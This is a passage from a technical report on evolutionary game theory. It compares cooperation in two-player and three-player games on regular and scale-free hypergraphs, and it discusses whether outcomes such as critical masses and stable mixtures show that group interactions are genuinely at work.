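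For example, suppose a quarter of the games have three players, with v₂ = 0.5, v₃ = 1.8 and b = 2.23c. The population settles at 24% cooperators if it starts with fewer than 78%, and at full cooperation if it starts with more. A few cooperators persist because a second contributor adds little in a two-player game, while three-player games favor cooperation when cooperators are common. Neither kind of game alone produces both a stable mixture and stable full cooperation.

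To measure the effect of structure, Llabrés and colleagues simulated 2,400 individuals who belonged on average to six pairs and two groups of three, with v₂ = 0.5 and v₃ = 1.5. Individuals summed their payoffs and compared themselves with one random co-player. When everyone belonged to the same number of pairs and the same number of groups of three, the results stayed close to the well-mixed solution. Llabrés and colleagues attribute this to the update rule and warn against concluding that regular hypergraphs never matter. Each individual also had ten co-players, and the effect of a regular graph shrinks as the number of neighbours grows.

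On scale-free hypergraphs, where a few hubs belong to many groups, cooperation appeared at lower values of b/c. The outcome also depended on the starting conditions, and in some cases two different mixtures of cooperators and defectors were stable along with full defection or full cooperation. When the first cooperators made up 5% of the population and occupied the hubs, cooperation took over at a much lower b/c than when they occupied the nodes with the fewest groups. Starting from those nodes, it took over at a higher b/c than in a well-mixed population. Cooperators succeeded most easily when the hubs for pairs were also the hubs for groups of three.

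A well-mixed formula cannot reproduce these results, because x alone does not specify which players cooperate. Summing payoffs probably contributes to hubs' advantage, since a hub collects payoffs from many more games than its neighbours do.

### Do these effects need group interactions?

Some researchers attribute such outcomes to group interactions themselves. In *Evolutionary games on simplicial complexes*, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied hypergraphs in which every subset of a group is also a group. They reported that cooperation came to dominate as group interactions became more common, and that strategies coexisted in a way that pairwise games could not reproduce on any network. In *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, Civilini and colleagues (2024) found that a larger share of three-player games led to an abrupt jump to cooperation, but only when there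 was a critical mass of cooperators at the start.

In *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, Pérez-Reche (2026) reviews this evidence and finds that neither study rules out a pairwise explanation. Guo and colleagues compared their model with only one pairwise model, and spatial structure is known to promote coexistence in pairwise games. Abrupt jumps and critical masses are common wherever behaviour reinforces itself. Pérez-Reche calls such outcomes "non-diagnostic" because models with and without group interactions can both produce them.

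The games in this report support that view. A two-player coordination game has a critical mass even in a well-mixed population, and a two-player snowdrift game has a stable mixture. Peer punishment ends defection on a graph even though its payoffs are sums over single co-players. One can therefore rewrite it as a set of two-player games in which neighbours meet more often than second neighbours. Using a hypergraph does not prove that a game involves group interaction either, because the linear public goods game remains a sum of two-player games on any hypergraph. A volunteer's dilemma, however, is a group interaction even on an ordinary graph, which links only pairs.

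Some outcomes rule out pairwise games, provided the alternatives are clearly specified. In a well-mixed population with two strategies, g(x) is a straight line for any two-player game or mixture of such games, so these games cannot produce the result of Llabrés and colleagues, in which a stable mixture and full cooperation are both possible. Their simulations on scale-free hypergraphs are weaker evidence against a pairwise game, because g(x) no longer determines the dynamics once hubs matter, and a pairwise game on the same network might also have several stable states.

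Pérez-Reche proposes that any claim of this kind should state which simpler models are allowed, what they have to reproduce and how closely. A pairwise model is usually enough to reproduce a jump or a mixture. But no sum of two-player games can match the payoffs of a volunteer's dilemma with three or more players in every possible group.
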